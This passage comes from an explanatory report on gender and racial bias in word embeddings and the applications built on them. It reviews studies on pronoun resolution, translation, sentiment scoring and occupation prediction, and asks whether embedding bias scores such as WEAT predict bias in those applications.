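The racial results are less stable. With the names from the résumé study, the effect remains large or nearly large after correction, but with the longer list of names from the original IAT, most of the effect disappears in both models. Both tests use the same pleasant and unpleasant words, so the difference comes from the names. Static embeddings associate some African American names with unpleasantness more than some European American names, but any single effect size for "racial bias" depends mostly on which names are tested.

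The occupation findings hold up well because they don't rely on analogies and three different measures produced them. Ono and colleagues did not rerun them on whitened vectors, but an artefact of the vectors' geometry would be very unlikely to correlate at 0.90 with women's share of 50 occupations, or to follow the census decade by decade. These comparisons with outside data are much better evidence than any p-value computed from the vectors alone. They support conclusions about long lists of words, such as whether occupations as a group lean towards men, but give little support to a score for a single word, as "hysterical" and "emotional" showed.

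## Do applications built on word embeddings treat groups differently?

In laboratory tests, researchers have found that applications built on word embeddings treat groups differently in pronoun resolution, translation, sentiment scoring and occupation prediction. It is harder to tell how much of each gap comes from the vectors, because an application also learns from its own labelled examples and often uses other resources. Of the four main studies, only the one on pronoun resolution replaced the vectors with debiased ones and measured the effect on the gap.

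### Whom does "she" refer to?

Coreference resolution is working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", a reader links "she" to the librarian because the sentence mentions knowledge of books. Changing "she" to "he" should not change that link.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test set of 3,160 sentences. Each sentence mentions two of 40 occupations and a pronoun that refers to one of them. US labour statistics determine which links between pronoun and occupation count as stereotypical. Since 84% of librarians are women, linking "she" to a librarian is pro-stereotypical and linking "he" is anti-stereotypical. The size of the majority makes no difference, so editors (52% women) count as a female occupation just as secretaries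 (95%) do.

In the hard sentences, such as the one about the analyst, only knowledge of the world shows who the pronoun refers to. Grammar also helps in the easy ones. For example, in "The farmer visited the librarian and asked him about the library hours", "him" can't be the farmer, because the pronoun would then be "himself".

Zhao and colleagues tested a rule-based system from Stanford, a statistical system from Berkeley that uses hand-designed features, and a neural network from the University of Washington, then the best published system. They scored each with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds. The average score across the three systems and both kinds of sentence was 21.1 points higher when the correct answer matched the stereotype. A separate paper, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*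 (2018), also found gender bias in three publicly available systems, using its own set of sentences, called Winogender.

### How much of the gap comes from the vectors

The neural network had two likely sources of bias, its training data and the GloVe word vectors it used as input. The training data, OntoNotes 5.0, is a collection of texts with the correct links marked. Over 80% of the people these texts refer to with "he" or "she" are male, and male mentions are more than twice as likely as female mentions to include a job title.

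To correct the training data, Zhao and colleagues made a gender-swapped copy of it. A program first replaced names with codes such as E1, because a name can reveal gender. It then swapped gendered words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", using rules drawn from phrases that crowd workers had rewritten. "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". Training on both versions removes most of the link between occupation and gender. To correct the input, they replaced GloVe with vectors debiased by the Bolukbasi team's method, which removes the gender direction.

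The table gives F1 scores on the development half of WinoBias, with the score for pro-stereotypical sentences before the slash and the score for anti-stereotypical ones after it. The last column gives the score on ordinary OntoNotes text.

| System | Changes | Hard sentences | Gap | Easy sentences | Gap | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | None | 76.0 / 49.4 | 26.6 | 88.7 / 75.2 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
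| Neural | Names replaced by codes | 73.5 / 51.2 | 22.3 | 86.3 / 70.3 | 16.0 | 66.4 |
| Neural | Codes, debiased vectors | 67.2 / 59.3 | 7.9 | 81.4 / 82.3 | −0.9 | 66.5 |
| Neural | Codes, swapped data | 65.1 / 59.2 | 5.9 | 86.5 / 83.7 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| Neural | Codes, debiased vectors, swapped data | 63.9 / 62.8 | 1.1 | 81.3 / 83.4 | −2.1 | 66.3 |
| Feature-based | None | 66.7 / 56.0 | 10.7 | 73.0 / 57.4 | 15.6 | 61.7 |
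| Feature-based | Names replaced by codes | 65.9 / 56.8 | 9.1 | 72.0 / 58.5 | 13.5 | 61.3 |
| Feature-based | Codes, balanced gender lists | 61.8 / 62.0 | −0.2 | 67.1 / 63.5 | 3.6 | 61.2 |
| Feature-based | Codes, swapped data | 65.0 / 57.3 | 7.7 | 72.8 / 63.2 | 9.6 | 61.0 |
| Feature-based | Codes, balanced lists, swapped data | 62.3 / 60.4 | 1.9 | 71.1 / 68.6 | 2.5 | 61.0 |
| Rule-based | None | 76.7 / 37.5 | 39.2 | 50.5 / 29.2 | 21.3 | 57.0 |

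(The gaps here are the differences between the two scores. Zhao and colleagues print 21.3 where subtraction gives 22.3.)

With names replaced by codes, the neural network's gap on hard sentences was 22.3 points. Debiased vectors alone cut it by 14.4 points, and swapped data alone cut it by 16.4. These cuts add up to more than the whole gap, so the effects of the two corrections must partly overlap. After the data had been swapped, debiasing the vectors removed only another 4.8 points. The vectors therefore account for about a fifth to about two thirds of the gap, depending on whether the data is corrected first.

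This overlap makes sense if the effect depends on both a vector that marks "nurse" as female and training examples that match "nurse" with "she". Removing either would then eliminate most of the effect.

The estimate is weaker if Zhao and colleagues used the Bolukbasi team's word2vec vectors. Switching to those vectors would have changed the algorithm and the training text as well as the gender component, and Zhao and colleagues did not report a run with the same vectors before debiasing.

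The other two systems show that an application can be biased without using word vectors. They use lists that count how often each noun phrase occurs in male and female contexts. The rule-based system had the largest gap. Balancing the counts almost closed the feature-based system's gap on hard sentences.

Closing the gap barely improved the neural network's average score on hard sentences, which went from 62.7 to 63.4, because it lost about as much on pro-stereotypical sentences as it gained on anti-stereotypical ones. Many of its earlier correct answers had depended on the stereotype. The gap is also larger when a sentence offers few other clues. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the genders in ordinary text from OntoNotes, the neural network's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, so WinoBias probably exaggerates how often the problem arises in such text.

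### Translating "the doctor" into Spanish

English "doctor" has no gender, but Spanish requires either "el doctor" or "la doctora". If only a pronoun in the English sentence shows the doctor's gender, a translation system has to work out whom the pronoun refers to in order to choose correctly. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tests this with WinoMT, a set of 3,888 sentences that combines WinoBias and Winogender. A program translates each sentence, finds the word that corresponds to the English occupation and reads its gender from its article or ending. Native speakers agreed with the program's labels 87% of the time, and with each other 90% of the time.

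They tested four commercial services (Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN) in up to eight languages, and two academic systems in one language each. Every system did better on stereotypical gender roles than on non-stereotypical ones in every language tested. The difference in F1 ranged from 5.3 points for SYSTRAN in Arabic to 47.3 for Amazon Translate in Hebrew. Google Translate got the gender right in 53.1% of the Spanish sentences, with an F1 difference of 21.3 points.

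Nearly all the systems also did better on men than on women. The exception, Microsoft's translations into German, had the highest accuracy of any combination (74.1%) and no difference between men and women, but a stereotype gap of 30.2 points. It did equally badly on female doctors and male nurses, so an audit that compared only men with women would have missed the problem.

Stanovsky and colleagues also put "pretty" before each woman's occupation and "handsome" before each man's. Google's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. The pronoun already showed each person's gender, so the system must have been responding to the gender associations of nearby words. Because the researchers could only send sentences to the commercial services and read the translations, they could not tell whether an error came from the word vectors, the translated texts used for training or some other component.

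### Scoring emotion

Sentiment software estimates how positive or emotional a text is. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, used a competition in which 50 teams submitted 219 sets of predictions, rating tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or overall positivity. The teams also had to run their systems on 8,640 sentences whose purpose they learned only afterwards. These sentences came from eleven templates and included pairs that differed only in the person mentioned, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and "The conversation with my dad was heartbreaking".

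Between 75% and 86% of the submissions, depending on the emotion, gave consistently higher scores to one gender. For race, the range was 76% to 92%, and the differences mostly followed stereotypes. On sadness, 35 of 46 submissions scored sentences with African American names higher and five scored them lower. On positivity, 29 of 36 scored sentences with European American names higher. Among submissions with a significant bias, the average difference was small, at less than 0.03 for gender and about 0.01 or less for race, but changing one gendered word could shift a score by as much as 0.34.

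Submissions with no significant bias could still be sensitive to gender. On anger, their scores changed by about 0.04 when the gender changed, roughly twice as much as the scores of submissions with a significant bias, but in inconsistent directions. Most of the submissions with no significant bias also did poorly on the actual tweets.

The teams used different algorithms, word vectors and emotion dictionaries, so the competition results can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The organisers' baseline used only the words in the labelled tweets, without word vectors or dictionaries. Its scores for the two sets of names differed by less than 0.002, in the opposite direction to most submissions, so the labelled tweets alone don't explain the common racial pattern. A name that never occurs in the training examples can't affect the score from a system without vectors, but it can affect the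 score from a system with them, because the name's vector may lie close to those of words that do occur there. The vectors are therefore a plausible source of the racial gap, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not test this.

### Predicting an occupation, and enlarging an imbalance

Recruiters sometimes use software to infer people's occupations from what they have written about themselves. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

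They measured the hit rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. A difference in hit rates between women and men violates equal opportunity. The difference closely followed the existing balance of the sexes in each occupation, with lower hit rates for women where there were few women and for men where there were few men.

Such a classifier enlarges the imbalance it starts from. In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Out of 10,000 surgeons, 1,460 would be women and 8,540 men, and the classifier would find about 796 of the women and 6,063 of the men. Women's share among the surgeons it found would be

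796 / (796 + 6,063) = 11.6%

The number of women per man is multiplied by the ratio of the two hit rates, 54.5/71 or 0.77. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the smaller group's share always falls when its hit rate is lower. If a second classifier with the same hit rates were applied only to the surgeons the first one identified, women's share would drop to about 9.2%. Equal hit rates would keep the share at 14.6%, so equal opportunity stops the imbalance from growing but doesn't reduce it. The calculation covers only people the software correctly labels as surgeons. A real shortlist would also include people it mislabelled, who could shift the share either way.

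The classifier behind the surgeon figures recorded only which words occur in each biography and did not use word embeddings. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared it with a classifier of the same type that received the average of the biography's fastText vectors, and with a neural network that received the vectors one by one. The table shows how strongly the gap in hit rates correlated with women's share of the occupation, with and without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" in the biographies. The last column shows how many predictions changed when the researchers removed the first name and swapped the other gendered words.

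| Input to the classifier | Correlation, all words | Correlation, gendered words removed | Predictions changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words occur | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Average of word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Word vectors in sequence | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The first two classifiers differ only in their input, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the embeddings. The correlations are nearly the same, so the pattern must come mainly from the biographies and their labels. Averaged vectors, however, made the classifier more than twice as sensitive to gendered words. The neural network used the same vectors but was the least sensitive of the three, so the effect depends on how the rest of the system uses them.

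Removing the gendered words narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy but did not eliminate them. A person's gender could still be predicted from the remaining text with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. A word left out of training could also still affect the neural network's predictions. When "she" appeared in test biographies, the network trained without it gave it even more weight than the version trained with it did. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, which relate a word missing from the training data to words that were in it.

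### Test results and harm to people

All four studies measured gaps in tests, and none documents harm to a particular person. Stanovsky and colleagues come closest because they tested products in public use, and anyone who entered the same sentences would have received the same mistranslations. Referring to a woman as a man in a translation is a representational harm, but the researchers wrote the sentences themselves and did not measure how often real users encountered such errors.

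None of these studies measured harm from software in actual use. De-Arteaga and colleagues used real people's biographies, but no employer acted on the predictions, and they call the allocation harms "potential". They also only simulated repeated screening. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested competition entries and leave open whether a difference of 0.03 would matter in use. A wrong pronoun link in the systems Zhao and colleagues tested would hurt someone only if another program relied on it. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment did record real employers' decisions, but these were made by people, not software.

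### Pronouns in current language models

The systems from 2018 are obsolete, and large language models, which don't use static word embeddings, now do the same work. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, October 2026) reported WinoBias results for five openly available models. Each model had to choose which of two people a pronoun referred to, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

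| Model | Pro-stereotypical, % correct | Anti-stereotypical, % correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 59.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.7 | 70.7 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 94.7 | 78.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.3 | 83.9 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.7 | 90.0 | 6.7 |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the F1 scores from 2018, but larger models clearly do better. Across the three Qwen models, the gap shrinks from 20.0 to 6.7 points as size increases. The smallest Llama model does little better than a coin toss when the answer goes against the stereotype. The trend suggests that much larger models would have even smaller gaps, but Marcuzzi and colleagues did not have the budget to test them.

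The scores may also understate the models' bias. WinoBias has been public since 2018, and the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) raises the concern that modern models have seen it in training. A model that had memorised the answers would get both versions of a sentence right, making the gap look smaller than it is.

Real users also make more language mistakes than the test sentences contain. Marcuzzi and colleagues added mistakes typical of people learning English, such as wrong prepositions. With errors in 10% to 20% of words, a normal rate for learners, the best model's gap rose from 6.7 points to between 9.2 and 10.4. Accuracy fell on both kinds of sentence, but more on the anti-stereotypical ones. The models relied more on the stereotype when a sentence was harder to process. The same was true of the older systems, which had larger gaps on WinoBias than on ordinary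 text.

### Gendered translation in 2026

Translation has improved too, though unevenly. In 2019 Google Translate gave the right gender in 39.6% of the WinoMT sentences in Italian. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, March 2026) reported 58.6% for TowerInstruct, a language model trained further for translation, and 60.9% for mBART, an older translation system. TowerInstruct started from Llama 2, a general model. The extra training raised accuracy on women from 23.3% to 52.0% but lowered accuracy on men from 80.8% to 72.9%.

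A system can translate a sentence correctly by luck if the stereotype fits. In November the same team therefore counted a translation as correct only if the system also got the same sentence right with the other pronoun. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, found that the best model, TowerPlus, passed this stricter test for 64.3% of the sentence pairs in Italian and 87.0% in Spanish. Gemma 2, the general model that TowerPlus builds on, passed for 10.2% and 20.4%.

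TowerPlus had become much better at following clues to gender, but it was no less likely to default to the masculine when a sentence gave no clue. When the pronoun was replaced with "they", it chose the masculine form 89% to 93% of the time, more often than Gemma 2 did.

Stereotypes matter less in TowerPlus than they did in older models. The pairs it solved were divided fairly evenly between male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech translation, likewise found almost no stereotype gap in systems that first transcribe speech and then translate it with models of this family, while other systems still relied on stereotypes. Widely used products also still make errors. In July 2026, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine "la governante" even though the sentence referred to the housekeeper as "he". This single example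 does not show how often such errors occur.

The masculine default also appears in large commercial systems. Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns are neutral. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, translated 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish and French with up to 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek and Google Translate. All the systems favoured masculine forms. In the Basque Country 96.5% of housekeepers are women, but on average the systems made housekeepers masculine in Spanish roughly 85% of the time, about 24 times the actual share of men in the job. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine.

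Grammar explains part of this, because Spanish and French use the masculine when gender is unknown, and a human translator might do the same. The systems' choices also partly reflected the labour market. For GPT-5 in Spanish, the share of feminine forms for an occupation had a correlation of 0.49 with women's share of its workers. In a second test, which translated real sentences about men or women into Basque, the quality hardly depended on gender. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

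Current models also make it harder to separate the vectors from the rest of the system. In 2018 researchers could replace the GloVe vectors and retrain. A language model learns its vectors together with its other parts, so researchers have to intervene inside the finished model. In the November paper, Manna and colleagues switched off up to 20 of the attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that respond most to the pronoun. Correct feminine forms became much less likely, while masculine ones hardly changed. This suggests that the model defaults to masculine forms unless these heads correct it. The experiment locates the correction but not the source of the default, which could be in the vectors or elsewhere in the model.

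## Does a bias score for the vectors predict bias in the application?

A bias score for the vectors predicts bias in the application only under narrow conditions. The two correlate closely when the application compares the same words as the score does, or ranks items directly by the similarity of their vectors. When developers train another model on top of the vectors, researchers have mostly found weak correlations or none.

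Researchers who debias an embedding often show that its WEAT score has fallen and assume that applications built on it will be fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences, and they knew of no research that had confirmed this assumption. They had reason to doubt it, since embeddings that do well on analogies and word similarity do not reliably do better in applications. Zhao and colleagues found that debiased vectors narrowed the gap in pronoun resolution, but they compared only two sets of vectors, and many more are needed to find out whether lower scores generally go with smaller gaps.

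### Making vectors more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed embeddings that differed in bias but little else, so they used two methods to make ordinary embeddings more or less biased.

Dataset balancing changes the text before training. A program looks for sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and sentences that go against it, such as "He was a talented housekeeper". Deleting some of the stereotypical sentences gives a less biased embedding, while deleting some of the sentences that go against the stereotype gives a more biased one. The deletions never exceeded 5% of the text.

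Attract-Repel changes the vectors after training. Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, designed it for another purpose, which was to pull synonyms such as "intelligent" and "brilliant" together and push antonyms such as "vacant" and "occupied" apart. The program works through small batches of word pairs. For a pair of vectors l and r that should attract, it finds the vector t in the rest of the batch that is closest to l, and computes a cost:

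max(0, δ + l · t − l · r)

It then does the same starting from r. Suppose l · r is 0.2, l · t is 0.5 and the margin δ is 0.6. The cost is 0.9, and it falls to zero only when l · r exceeds l · t by 0.6. For a pair that should repel, t is the vector furthest from l, and the two products change places:

max(0, δ + l · r − l · t)

A last term adds a cost for moving any vector away from its original position, which preserves most of what the embedding had learned.

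To reduce bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues entered "she" and "analyst" as synonyms and "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms. To increase it, they did the reverse. They took their word lists from the three WEAT gender tests (career and family, maths and arts, science and arts) and added similar words to bring them to between 200 and 400 words.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test projection, the Bolukbasi team's method of removing the gender direction. They expected it to lower the WEAT score without changing bias in the application, because Gonen and Goldberg had found that words keep the same neighbours after a projection. Zhao and colleagues found a narrower gap after a projection, which counts somewhat against this prediction.

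### Pronouns and hate speech in two languages

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained an application with each embedding and kept the vectors fixed during training. The applications were the University of Washington's coreference system, tested on WinoBias, and hate speech detectors for English and Spanish tweets.

Hate speech detection is a useful test of bias because both kinds of error do harm. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the detector flags. If precision is low for tweets about women, a platform that relies on the detector will censor harmless posts about them, and if recall is low, abuse of women will stay online. The team labelled English test tweets by hand as aimed at men, women or neither, and compared precision and recall between the groups.

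Even with unmodified vectors, the gap in precision between tweets aimed at men and those aimed at women depended on the embedding algorithm. Precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

No correlation between WEAT and the gaps held across conditions. The clearest link was in coreference, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps in both precision and recall for word2vec, but none for fastText. For English hate speech there was no overall relationship, and the recall gap rose with WEAT when the team used Attract-Repel but fell with WEAT when they used dataset balancing.

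FastText may be less predictable because moving one word also moves others that share its letter sequences. Language models also split words into parts, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected them to be even less predictable.

The Spanish tests required new word lists. In the existing translation of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine (*ciencia*, *geometría*, *novela*), and words of the same grammatical gender have similar vectors regardless of social bias. The team replaced many of these nouns with adjectives in both forms, such as *científico* and *científica*. They also wrote a test of bias against migrants, which compares names like Brayan and Shirley with names like Agustina and Sebastián. Neither test showed a positive correlation overall. The migrant test showed one in a single narrow condition, which the team attributed to noise because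 they had fewer data points in Spanish.

They concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

### Matching the word lists

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measurements had mostly concerned different stereotypes. One of the WEAT tests measures whether maths words are closer to male words than arts words are, while WinoBias tests whether a system links "he" to physicians and "she" to secretaries. An embedding's score could therefore change on one test and stay the same on the other.

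They therefore took the WEAT lists from the application's own test data. For WinoBias, the lists were its stereotypically male occupations, its stereotypically female occupations, "he" and "him", and "she" and "her". They repeated the experiment in English with 45 embeddings for each combination of algorithm and word lists: the original, 20 from dataset balancing and 24 from Attract-Repel. The table gives the rank correlation between the WEAT effect size and the gap in the application. For the standard lists, it gives the range of correlations over three WEAT tests.

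| Gap in the application | word2vec, matched lists | word2vec, standard lists | fastText, matched lists | fastText, standard lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, hard sentences (F1) | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
| WinoBias, easy sentences (F1) | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech, men − women (precision) | −0.11 | −0.08 to −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.19 |
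| Hate speech, men − women (recall) | 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, white − African American (precision) | 0.24 | −0.07 to −0.03 | 0.09 | −0.17 to −0.12 |
| Hate speech, white − African American (recall) | −0.20 | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.03 to 0.08 |

Across precision, recall and F1, the WinoBias correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.91 with matched lists and from −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard ones. This apparent reversal of the earlier finding is hard to interpret because Katô and Miyao used each set of lists both to change the vectors and to score them. In the matched runs, they moved the WinoBias occupations towards or away from "he" and "she", which should affect both the score and the system's choice of pronoun. In the standard runs, they moved words for careers, maths, science and art, and may have barely changed the vectors for most of the occupations.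 If so, the WinoBias gap would probably have changed little, whichever list they scored with. Scoring the same 45 embeddings with both lists would have separated the effect of the scoring list from the effect of moving different words.

The matched result is still good evidence about cause, because only the vectors differed within a run, while the application and its labelled training data stayed the same. A correlation of about 0.9 therefore means that the position of the occupation words affects which person the system links "she" to. But the 45 embeddings in each run were all variants of a single original, so the result doesn't show that WEAT can pick the fairer of two embeddings from different companies.

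Even when the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system's F1 was about 0.1 (10 points on the scale used earlier) higher on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. Some gap is expected, since the system also learns from its labelled training data. Katô and Miyao warn that someone who used WEAT instead of WinoBias could underestimate the bias.

### Why the score works for pronouns and not for tweets

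WinoBias tests which occupation word a system matches with a pronoun, and WEAT compares the vectors of the same words, so the score and the task cover nearly the same subject.

Katô and Miyao suggest that the correlation disappears because a hate speech detector classifies a whole message. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful. For example, the invented tweet "My idiot brother won again and I couldn't be prouder of him" uses "idiot" with two male words but is affectionate. The detector learned from about 76,000 labelled tweets how to weigh words in combination, and moving the vector for "idiot" closer to the vector for "him" has no simple effect on that. The explanation is plausible, but Katô and Miyao did not test it, and they had only these two kinds of task to compare.

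The matching was also looser for hate speech. WinoBias supplies its lists ready-made, but for the tweets Katô and Miyao had to find words characteristic of each label. They used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(label, w) = log₂ (share of w among words in tweets with that label / share of w among words in all tweets)

If "idiot" made up 8 in every 10,000 words of hateful tweets and 2 in every 10,000 words overall, its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with hateful tweets would be log₂(8/2) = 2. The researchers then chose words by hand from the top candidates. The hateful list for the gender test included "idiot" and "stupid", which makes sense, but the list of harmless words included "thanks", "long", "national" and a dash. It isn't clear what stereotype a word's distance from "long" would measure.

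The hate speech results weakly suggest a real effect. If an embedding ties a group more closely to hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets from or about that group, which should raise recall and lower precision. All eight correlations with matched lists have the expected signs. But only the correlation of 0.33 is statistically significant, and the eight are not independent, because precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions. With fastText, the standard gender lists did about as well as the matched ones.

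The racial comparison is further complicated because it depends on how the author of a tweet writes, while WEAT concerns words that refer to a group or are typical of it. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, use a thought experiment to show how much these can differ. In an imagined country, southerners use "northern" as an insult, and northerners never use the word. A classifier trained on everyone's messages learns to treat "northern" as negative. Removing that association makes the classifier worse at interpreting southerners' complaints and no better at interpreting northerners' messages. Debiasing a group's name improves the classifier's performance for that group only if its members use the name more than other people do, or use it differently.

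Cabello and colleagues also compared 13 language models on three association scores and on how well each model's guesses for a missing word matched the answers of men and of women, and found no consistent relationship. The scores also disagreed with one another. For one version of BERT, one score showed a lean towards "she" and another towards "he". Cabello and colleagues reported only the direction of each correlation, so the thought experiment is the more useful part of the paper. It does not cast doubt on the WinoBias results, which concern people mentioned in a text, not its authors or readers.

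### Nineteen language models

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. It measured how much each model's association scores varied between groups defined by gender, race or religion. It then measured how much results varied between the same kinds of groups in two toxic-text detectors and in sentences the models generated.

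Few of the correlations were significantly positive. For gender, those with CEAT, a version of WEAT for contextual vectors, ranged from −0.12 to 0.21. Matching the word lists to the task raised some of them. When Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with toxicity in the models' own sentences rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender but stayed at 0.41 for race. The gender correlations with the two detectors rose only to 0.04 and 0.17, so, as with static vectors, matching made little difference when a classifier had to label a whole message.

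These results are weaker evidence against a link than they may appear. The writing tests excluded at least seven of the models, and with 12 left, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The models also differed in size, design and training text, and Katô and Miyao point out that none had been debiased. Noise in either the vector scores or the application scores pulls a correlation towards zero, and the application scores depend on settings. In a small test with GPT-2, raising the "temperature", which makes its word choice more random, increased the share of sentences rated negative from 4.6% to 15.6%.

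Delobelle et al. (2022), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, likewise found no tangible evidence of a link between bias scores for language models' embeddings and bias in applications. Many of the bias measures were incompatible with one another and depended heavily on the choice of sentence templates, word lists and embeddings. They recommend avoiding measures based on embeddings and testing for bias in applications instead.

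### CLIP with and without further training

CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, so a photograph lies near its caption. Developers often use it as the visual part of a larger system. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias in CLIP carries over to such systems. From 29 versions of CLIP, they selected ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model through a small network and trained that network to describe pictures and answer questions about them.

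Of 28 correlations between the original bias and the bias of the finished system, none was significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), but it compared bias by ethnicity in CLIP with a different measure, bias by skin tone in the finished system. Ten models are too few to detect anything but a strong link. Ramos and colleagues propose that the versions of CLIP became more alike because training had to fit each one to the same fixed language model. The average similarity between their vector spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994. If the finished systems are nearly the same, differences between the original versions can't explain much about bias in the finished systems.

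They also found that a single score hides a lot of variation. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole set of photographs had the highest bias on photographs with guitars.

Bias scores predicted bias in the application much better in a study that used models without further training. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, used two versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, for search. In one experiment they took 1,000 photographs of people from each of six groups, such as Black women, and based the bias score on how much closer each photograph lay to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then used the model to retrieve the 500 texts most similar to each photograph and averaged how positive those texts were. Across 114 analyses of this kind, the correlation between the score and the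 search results averaged 0.83.

A high correlation is unsurprising, because the bias score and the search both use cosines between the same vectors, but it was only 0.51 for Asian men in BLIP-2 when a text was used to search for images. The finding matters for any software that ranks people by vector similarity alone, since no later training step can weaken the association. Taken with the results of Ramos and colleagues, it suggests that further training can break the link between the bias score and bias in the application. But Ghate and colleagues correlated scores across the images or texts within one model, whereas Ramos and colleagues compared whole models.

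This difference also affects how to read *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), which studied language models that users adapt by writing instructions, without changing the model's internal numbers. For each of WinoBias's 40 occupations, the paper measured how much more often a model chose the occupation when the sentence contained "he" than when it contained "she". It did this once from the probabilities the model gave to the possible continuations and once from the model's answers to written questions. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more in every model tested. A high correlation across occupations shows that the pattern persists, but the amount of bias can still change. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple question, although the same occupations still leaned the same way. Both measurements also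 record the model's behaviour, and neither is computed from vectors.

In newer models, a strong association can have little effect on decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, eight models estimated the social status of people with various Chilean surnames, then scored otherwise identical applicants with those surnames. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but its applicant scores hardly differed. Across the eight models, the correlation between bias in the status estimates and bias in the applicant scores was 0.20 (p = 0.63), an estimate too imprecise to rule out a moderate link.

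### What a bias score can be used for

A bias score is most useful for studying the text itself. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend WEAT for studying bias in what people write. Garg and colleagues studied this kind of bias when they compared a century of American text with the census. In such studies the vectors summarise the text, and no application is involved.

Developers can also use a score to check that a change to the vectors worked as intended. If someone has tried to separate "she" from "nurse", a WEAT with those words will show whether they succeeded. A high score can suggest what to test next. An embedding that strongly associates men with careers is worth testing with job titles before anyone uses it to sort job applications.

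A low score gives little reassurance that the application is unbiased. The score may use words that don't matter to the application, and even if it uses the right ones, the application can learn the same stereotype from its own training data. If a system ranks by cosine alone, a score that uses its actual queries and documents is close to a direct test. If the application has a trained model on top of the vectors, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say a developer can either search for a combination of word lists, algorithm and debiasing method for which the score predicts the application's bias, or measure that bias directly. The search requires measuring the application's bias many times, so it may well be more work than the direct test.

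## Can social bias be removed from word vectors?

Developers can remove a chosen direction from word vectors, which also removes the bias that most scores measure. Removing everything that would let software guess gender is much harder and can destroy useful information. After developers applied the best-known method, a classifier could still sort words by their original gender bias with 89% accuracy. Later methods come with proofs, but these cover only simple predictors or assume conditions that real data rarely meet.

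### Hard debiasing

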